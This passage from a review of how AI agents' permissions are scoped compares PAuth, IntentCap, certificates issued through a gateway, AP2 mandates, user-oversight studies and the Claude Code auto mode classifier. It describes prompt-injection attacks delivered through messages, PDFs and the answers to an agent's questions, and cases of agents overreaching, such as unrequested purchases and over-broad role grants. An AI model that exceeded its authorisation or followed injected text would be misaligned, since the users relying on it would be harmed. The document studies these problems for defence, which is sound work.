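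PAuth accepted the 100 tasks only after the researchers rewrote the 29 whose wording was incomplete. With the original wording, it accepted only 71 without asking the user. One original task was to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" on Slack, using details in a message from Bob to Alice. The rewritten version gives the colleague's name and email address and the names of two channels. Without these details, the slice contains a placeholder that no value can match, so PAuth always asks the user about a call that depends on it.

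In practice, Sharma et al. expect the agent to do this rewriting. The agent reads the message, puts the colleague's address into a new version of the task, highlights the address and asks the user to sign. So the agent may have read untrusted text before it proposes the wording that defines its own permissions. If the message contains a planted address, the only protection is the user's check of the highlighted text. AuthBench did not test this, because the researchers supplied the details themselves.

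### Whether ambiguity is a separate problem

PAuth's guarantee assumes that the task is unambiguous, that the server's model translates it correctly, and that the user carefully reviews every task before submitting it. Sharma and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that ambiguity and excessive permissions are separate problems, since OAuth permits too much even when the request is clear. They suggest that an agent could handle ambiguity by restating the task for the user to confirm, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary before booking.

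Either problem can occur without the other, but PAuth connects them by making the text of the task the source of the permission. Under OAuth, a misreading affects what the agent tries to do, but under PAuth it can also affect what the server will accept.

In one AuthBench task, for example, a user who has just moved asks the agent to update an address and a rent payment, and to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The slice searches the ten most recent transactions for the first in which the user received exactly 10.00, and permits a refund to that sender. It doesn't check whether the sender is a friend. The slice is a model's interpretation of the request. That interpretation is sensible and usually right, but if two people had each sent 10.00, PAuth would strictly enforce a refund to whichever of them came first in the list.

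The evidence that models translate simple tasks correctly is encouraging. Two of the researchers inspected the slices GPT-4.1 produced for all 100 tasks and found no errors. Three other models also made no mistakes on the subsets they tried. Sharma and colleagues add that most errors would be harmless, because a wrong slice would usually fail to match the legitimate call and the user would be asked an unnecessary question. A bad call would get through only if the wrong slice happened to match its recipient and amount.

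That argument is convincing when an attacker has chosen the recipient, but less so when the agent makes an honest mistake. The agent and the server use language models to read the same sentence, so they may misread it in the same way, as the circularity objection predicts. If both pick the wrong sender for the refund, the call will match the slice and nobody will ask the user.

As for the third assumption, the user reviews only one description instead of a series of consent screens, but has to read it closely enough to notice what it leaves open.

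### Giving each source its own fields

A system can leave less to interpretation by taking important values directly from things the user has selected or named. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes such a system, IntentCap. In the paper's example, a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract the tables, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue (a report or task entry) in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs should determine what goes into the spreadsheets and perhaps the text of the issue, but never which repository the agent uses.

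A hidden instruction in a PDF could direct the agent to create issues in an attacker's repository. Even without an attacker, the agent can choose the wrong repository if it mistakes a table heading for the repository's name. A list of permitted functions doesn't prevent either error, because the task requires the function that creates issues.

IntentCap gives the agent a lease, which is a short-lived permission for a specific operation. Each field of the lease has to come from one particular source:

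| Source | What it may supply | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, selected objects, destinations and approvals | The two PDFs and the repository `org/proj` |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Extract the tables, save them, report |
| Function descriptions | The form of the call and the scope of its credential | How to call the function that creates issues |
| The runtime environment | Values observed during the task | The contents of the tables |

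A language model proposes the lease, but ordinary software decides whether to accept it. The proposal must point to where the user's request names the repository. A lease for `org/proj` passes this check, while one for the attacker's repository fails before the agent can make the call, because the user never wrote that name. The lease covers one issue and expires after its first use, so it can't authorise a duplicate. It can narrow what the user authorised but never widen it, and if the agent passes part of the work to another agent, that agent gets an even narrower lease.

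ToolFence also ties arguments to their sources, but a model decides for each task which source an argument should come from. IntentCap fixes in advance which sources are allowed, and does so for approvals and procedures as well as arguments. It takes the user's authority from structured parts of the message, such as selected files and named destinations. If the user attaches a document whose origin is unclear, IntentCap doesn't let it supply any authority.

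This leaves the model less to interpret, but the model still proposes the operation and chooses among the values the user has authorised. If the user mentions two repositories, it can choose the wrong one. The text of the issue may draw on anything in the PDFs, including a table the user didn't want to publish. The request "send the Q3 summary to my manager" contains no address for the software to compare, so the user would have to select one or authorise some way of looking it up.

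Zheng and colleagues tested the checks by replaying events from AgentDojo, MCPTox and two other benchmarks. IntentCap accepted no unsafe action in 3,746 security-sensitive events. It also allowed all 3,813 legitimate actions in a test based on one of the benchmarks, so it did not avoid unsafe actions by refusing everything.

Merging the four sources into a single trusted one caused the software to wrongly accept 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have rejected, or 94%. Merging only two sources let through between 43% and 50% of the events in the three combinations reported. Keeping the sources apart therefore accounted for nearly all of the protection in this test. This is good evidence that the separation matters for the attacks in these benchmarks, though other attacks may depend less on one source supplying a value that should come from another.

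Zheng and colleagues' result of zero describes the software's decisions about replayed events. They haven't yet measured how often attacks succeed against a complete agent at work, or tested attacks designed to make the system mislabel a source or propose a misleading lease. An attacker who knew the rules might try to get text labelled as the user's.

### Certificates written by a model

In most requests, the user hasn't already selected the files and destinations. Zhu and Wang's system can have a model turn an ordinary request into a certificate, the short-lived record of permissions that the gateway enforces. The certificate lists which kinds of action the request allows, on which records and with what effects, along with an expiry time and a measure of the model's confidence.

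If a user asks for a new entry dated yesterday with an amount of 23.50, the certificate permits a draft of one entry for that date, with an amount no higher than 23.50 plus a small tolerance. A call with an amount of 2,350 fails the check. If the model's confidence is low or the action is risky, the gateway asks for clarification, saves a draft for review or requires confirmation, depending on the case, instead of executing the call immediately.

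Some requests need more than one certificate. When a user writes "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the first certificate permits only reading and summarising. The gateway issues a second one for the deletion after the user has chosen a record, so the user, not the model, decides whether the duplicate is number 123 or 124.

A certificate can only narrow the organisation's standing policy. If the request is misread, the certificate may be too broad for that request, but it can never be broader than the policy. The gateway also has to estimate a call's effects correctly, since a function may do more than its description indicates.

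Zhu and Wang first tested the gateway with certificates they had written themselves. In all 74 scripted cases involving an attack or an ambiguous request, the gateway without certificates either left an unjustified high-risk function visible or accepted a call that didn't fit the request, while the gateway with certificates did neither. Neither version completed an unsafe action, because the underlying gateway already held risky actions for review.

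The results were much worse when models wrote the certificates. Three open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next-80B) identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the right limits on records in only 18% to 58%. Choosing between reading and deleting was evidently easier for them than specifying which records to read or delete, and a list of permitted functions requires only the choice of action.

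In the full test, the same models wrote the certificates and made the calls. None of the 198 runs with an attack or an ambiguous request ended in an unsafe action, but the gateway accepted 40 drafts that didn't fit the request. Some had inflated amounts, and others were attempted deletions disguised as record creation. In 24 of the 40 cases, the certificate contained no limits on records or effects. A draft changes nothing until someone approves it, but it takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead them into approving it.

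The system also completed none of the 108 ordinary runs without human review. In 36 it produced a draft, and in 67 the model made a malformed call that the gateway couldn't use. Stronger models would probably make fewer of these errors. Zhu and Wang later applied a stricter check on the certificates' limits to the saved results. It would have eliminated all 40 bad drafts but cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. They designed the check after seeing the failures, so it might do less well on new tasks.

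The absence of unsafe actions is not evidence that the certificates worked, because Zhu and Wang did not run the same models without certificates, and the underlying gateway had prevented unsafe actions by itself in the scripted test. The 40 drafts are more informative because they show how often a model's certificate failed to narrow the permissions to match the request.

### Payment mandates

The payments industry is developing its own scope declarations. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The protocol's central element is the mandate. Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* quotes the launch description of a mandate as a "tamper-proof" signed contract that serves as proof of a user's instructions. *Agents of Commerce* describes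 an early version of AP2 with three types of mandate, and the current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two.

A checkout mandate tells the merchant what the agent may buy. A payment mandate tells the companies that handle the money what it may pay. If the user is present, both refer to a final basket that the user has seen. If the user will be away, the user signs "open" mandates that contain conditions instead. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below 100 dollars. The process then works as follows:

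1. The agent works out what the user wants and repeats back what it expects to buy.
2. It writes the conditions into the open mandates, such as the acceptable shoes, the permitted merchants and the highest price.
3. A screen controlled by ordinary software, without a language model, shows the conditions to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates.
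4. When the price falls, the agent puts together a purchase and signs it with its own key.
5. The merchant checks the basket against the user's conditions, and the payment provider checks the payment. Both have to use ordinary code for this.

These conditions can be quite exact. One example in the documentation requires one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one particular pair of socks. A basket with the red shoes and the socks passes, but one that has both pairs of shoes or lacks the socks fails. The merchant sees only the conditions it needs for its check, whereas PAuth sends the whole task to every server.

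Requiring a mandate would also have helped the journalist whose agent bought eggs when he had only asked it to find some. A merchant using AP2 must receive a valid mandate before it completes a sale, and the journalist had not authorised one. This protection applies only to purchases made through AP2, so an agent that can use a saved card on an ordinary website could still buy the eggs.

AP2 lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among its principles, but the agent still infers the user's intent in the first two steps. It fills in the mandates "after it has determined what task the user wishes it to perform", and the specification leaves open how it should do so. The merchant can verify only that someone approved the result. If the agent selects the wrong model of shoe and the user doesn't notice, all the later checks will pass. AP2 also permits an arrangement in which the agent's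 provider signs with its own key instead of the user's, so the merchant also has to trust the provider that the user approved.

Some wishes are hard to turn into conditions. Another example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than 1,000 dollars. The number of tickets and the price are easy to express, but none of the standard conditions covers distance from a stage. The agent would have to list the acceptable tickets, or the companies involved would have to agree on a new type of condition. A merchant can also bring the user back to confirm the purchase if the request doesn't identify a specific product.

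The mandates are also useful after the sale. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's action to whoever authorised it and contest it, and they found few documented systems that reliably allow this. AP2 keeps the signed mandates with signed receipts from the merchant and the payment processor, so the parties can use them as evidence in a dispute. If the user approved the wrong shoes without noticing, that evidence may support the merchant.

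## How well people state and supervise an agent's scope

When software enforces a scope statement exactly, any mistake in the statement becomes a mistake in what the agent may do. PAuth, for example, relies on users to read each task carefully before they sign it. People can state what they want in four ways, and each demands something different of them:

- They can write a policy in advance, such as "never delete anything", before they know which actions it will cover.
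- They can select an object or a recipient in an interface, for example by picking the one file to attach.
- They can approve or refuse a single action when the agent proposes it.
- They can answer a question from the agent, such as which Bob should get the money.

### Writing rules in advance

A standing policy is appealing because people write it once, instead of deciding about every call while they are busy with something else. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such policies stop more overreach than the alternatives. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. It proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a 35-dollar ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The other seven were overreach:

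- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding travel insurance for 12 dollars
- buying a lounge pass for 25 dollars
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading recent bank transactions
- reading private messages

One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Software then applied these rules. Five required actions, such as searching the inbox, had none of these consequences and ran automatically.

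| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything and 14.5 points less than the group with the model, though only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

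None of the designs blocked many required actions. The first group let through 94.1% of them and the second 96.9%. In the third, "never" rules blocked 11 of 385 required actions. Yan added some participants to the third group later, without random assignment. Among participants assigned at random, the third group completed 3.8 percentage points more of the required actions than the first, which could be chance, and still blocked much less overreach.

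The rules had so little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of those 199, or 66.8%, compared with 40.3% and 46.1% in the other groups. Selection may explain part of this gap, since people who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts. It can't explain the overall result, which counts every overreach action for every participant.

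Private information is the clearest case. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking any legitimate action. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Participants also sometimes went against the judgments they had made about similar actions before the simulated day. In 56 cases, a participant who had said "never" to an example was later prompted about the matching overreach action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

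Yan counts an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, even when the participant approved it. But if the authorised scope is whatever the user has allowed, approving the lounge pass brings it within scope. On that definition, the 133 approvals show people extending the scope when an agent asks, and some of the extensions were probably welcome. At least 84% of each group approved the call to the airport. The study was also a simulation, in which nobody spent their own money or exposed their own messages.

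Still, the weak point in the study was the participants' approvals. The reviewing model flagged all seven overreach actions for the participants to review, and they approved nearly half. Refusing every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked the ride to the airport.

A policy based on consequences also needs software that can identify which functions have those consequences. Yan labeled the functions by hand for the experiment and separately tested a model that classified 120 real functions from their descriptions. Under simulated "never" rules, the model's errors let through 14% of the functions that should have been blocked and blocked 4% of those that should have been allowed.

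### Selecting the object itself

People can be more exact when they select the thing they mean. In *User-Driven Access Control*, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012) proposed basing permissions on such selections. At the time, Android applications asked for permissions at installation and kept them permanently. Apple's iOS showed a prompt on first use, which seemed unnecessary to anyone who already wanted to grant access and so taught people to ignore prompts. Choosing a file works better. When an application needs a photo, the system opens its own file chooser, the user picks one, and the application receives only that photo.

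Roesner and colleagues extended this from files to cameras, locations, contacts and other resources through "access control gadgets", which are buttons that the system controls and applications display. Clicking the camera gadget takes the picture and grants permission to take it. The application can't redraw the button, and the system activates it only after it has been fully visible for at least 200 milliseconds, so that it can't appear just as the user is about to tap something else. The system also accepts only clicks from a physical device, and clicking a counterfeit button grants no permission. In two studies, with 139 and 186 users, the design matched people's expectations better than existing systems did.

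This would resolve some cases that a list of permitted functions can't handle. If the user picks the manager from a contact list, the model doesn't have to infer the address for the Q3 summary. IntentCap does something similar by taking the PDFs from the user's selection.

Inferring permission from a user's gestures, such as clicks, works less well for tasks with many steps. The user has to be present and know which object to choose, but someone who asks an agent to pay a bill may not know the payee until the agent has opened the bill. The agent's own clicks would not be evidence of what the user wants, so the user would have to click at every sensitive step of a long task, which is partly what people use agents to avoid. Roesner and colleagues also allow grants that last for a session or permanently. These save clicks, but each access no longer corresponds to a separate gesture by the user.

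A gesture also specifies little about what should happen to the object afterwards. Roesner and colleagues leave this outside their design, and note that an application that already holds a user's data can leak it over the network. Selection is therefore most useful for inputs and destinations that a user can name at the start.

### Supervising a plan

Users can supervise an agent by reviewing its plan. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of overseeing an agent that operates a computer, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people as much with stopping such actions once they were visible. Intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. Involving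 people more was not enough by itself, and participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result.

Mittal and colleagues propose organising the task around the user's "mandate", meaning the user's expectations for how the agent should carry it out. The user would see the plan before work starts, oversee changes to the mandate during the task instead of approving each action, and get evidence such as screenshots at the end. An agent booking travel would have to ask the user before adding insurance, but could open another airline's website without asking. This suits long tasks better than a prompt for every call. However, a person or system has to detect when a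 step changes the mandate, and a model doing this would again have to infer what the user meant.

### Approving one action at a time

An approval prompt can show the user the exact operation, including its recipient and amount, before it happens. This is in principle the most precise of the four acts, but people often stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts in Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. These rates alone prove little, because most commands are routine and a user may reject a plan simply because it is poor.

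Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care, and Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, though, because they were low from the start.

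Users also bypass permission prompts. About half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and these rules were often broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People may not notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which draws on interviews and observations, distinguishes feeling vigilant from being vigilant. In its first study, with 12 participants, people often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight. Yan's participants likewise reported high control in all three groups, however much overreach they had approved. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe, and an attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with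 requests. In Yan's study, the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach, but 18 decisions in a few minutes don't show how people would do after a day of prompts.

### Letting a model approve instead

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview in March, and it became the default on most Claude Code subscription plans in August. Ordinary rules allow file reads and edits inside the project folder. Most other calls go to a classifier, a model that decides whether the user authorised the action.

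Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user never identified that job. The agent then looks for a safer approach. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

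Auto mode can catch errors in a function's arguments that a list of function names can't. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, but the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it. Auto mode also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with testers.

Auto mode is less reliable at catching honest overreach. In an earlier test, its classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the history of the code. The circularity objection therefore applies to auto mode too. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't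 replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The evidence supports it as an improvement on approving prompts out of habit, as many people do.

### Inferring intent or asking for it

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe two paths. On one, a model infers what the user wants and checks the agent's actions against that. On the other, the user states it through policies, approvals and limits. They consider the second more fundamental, for five reasons:

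1. Requests are imprecise, and a model that judges actions against a request inherits its gaps.
2. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so a better model can't supply it.
3. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that guards it.
4. Software can check a rule such as "read only files in this folder" exactly, whereas a model asked whether some other file is relevant to the task has to guess.
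5. Companies have chosen this path. Of 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined as of April 2026, 16 let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval and 14 accepted policies, while none checked actions against an inferred intent.

The fifth reason is weaker now. Claude Code was one of the 21 products, and its default mode now relies on a model to interpret what the user authorised. Wide use also doesn't show that a method works, and Wang and colleagues themselves call current human participation broken. People tire of approvals, clicks on "always allow" accumulate, and the rules that ordinary users can write are mostly plain sentences that the agent must interpret. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, also found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control across 21 research proposals and five commercial agents.

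The third reason is weaker against a classifier that never sees the results of the agent's calls. The fourth reason holds for a folder, but when Yan's participants had the chance to state rules, they mostly chose not to settle anything.

The second reason seems right, since no classifier can know which of two Bobs the user had in mind. But this only supports asking the user about Bob, not about every file the agent opens. The case for inference is that a model doesn't tire, requires no effort from the user, can apply a strict default to thousands of routine calls, and can stop when the request doesn't give enough information. Wang and colleagues accept that models can help by drafting policies for the user to edit and looking for ambiguities before work begins. They cite a system that predicted users' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which is useful for a draft but leaves roughly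 one decision in seven wrong.

### Answering the agent's questions

An agent that asks the user a question before starting work gets missing information that only the user has. In AuthorizationBench, agents that contacted the user overreached less often, though asking may not have been the reason. But Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *ASPI* that asking can give attackers another way to target the agent.

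Their benchmark has 728 scenarios built from AgentDojo. In one version, the user's request is complete and hostile instructions arrive in the ordinary results of a function. In the other, the request lacks one necessary detail, such as a recipient or a date. The agent asks for it, and the hostile instructions arrive with the answer. The task and the attacker's goal stay the same. Most of the ten models did much worse in the second version, as these five show:

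| Model | Attacks that succeeded, complete request | Attacks that succeeded, after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | near zero | near zero |

The main danger is hostile text in the answer to the agent's question, which the agent requested to get information it needs. Asking the question doesn't explain the increase by itself. When the hostile text stayed in ordinary function results, having asked a question raised the attack's success rate slightly for some models, lowered it for others and made almost no difference for the rest. Agents under attack often completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so a user who checks only the requested result could miss the attack.

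How much this matters depends on who can write to the channel that carries the answer. Sehwag and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert text there. That is plausible if the reply passes through a shared workspace or another program, but much less plausible if the user types it directly into a protected window. Claude Opus 4.7's result also shows that a model can ask questions without becoming easy to attack in this way.

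Limiting the agent's functions after it received an answer to its question helped only partly, lowering the attack success rate from 35.7% to 23.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 24.3% to 19.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A filter that removed suspicious passages lowered the rates to 27.0% and 12.3%, respectively. The restriction couldn't remove functions the task needed, and the filter struggled when the answer mixed hostile text with the detail the agent had asked for. The test allowed one question about one missing detail, and Sehwag and colleagues expect longer exchanges to give attackers more opportunities.
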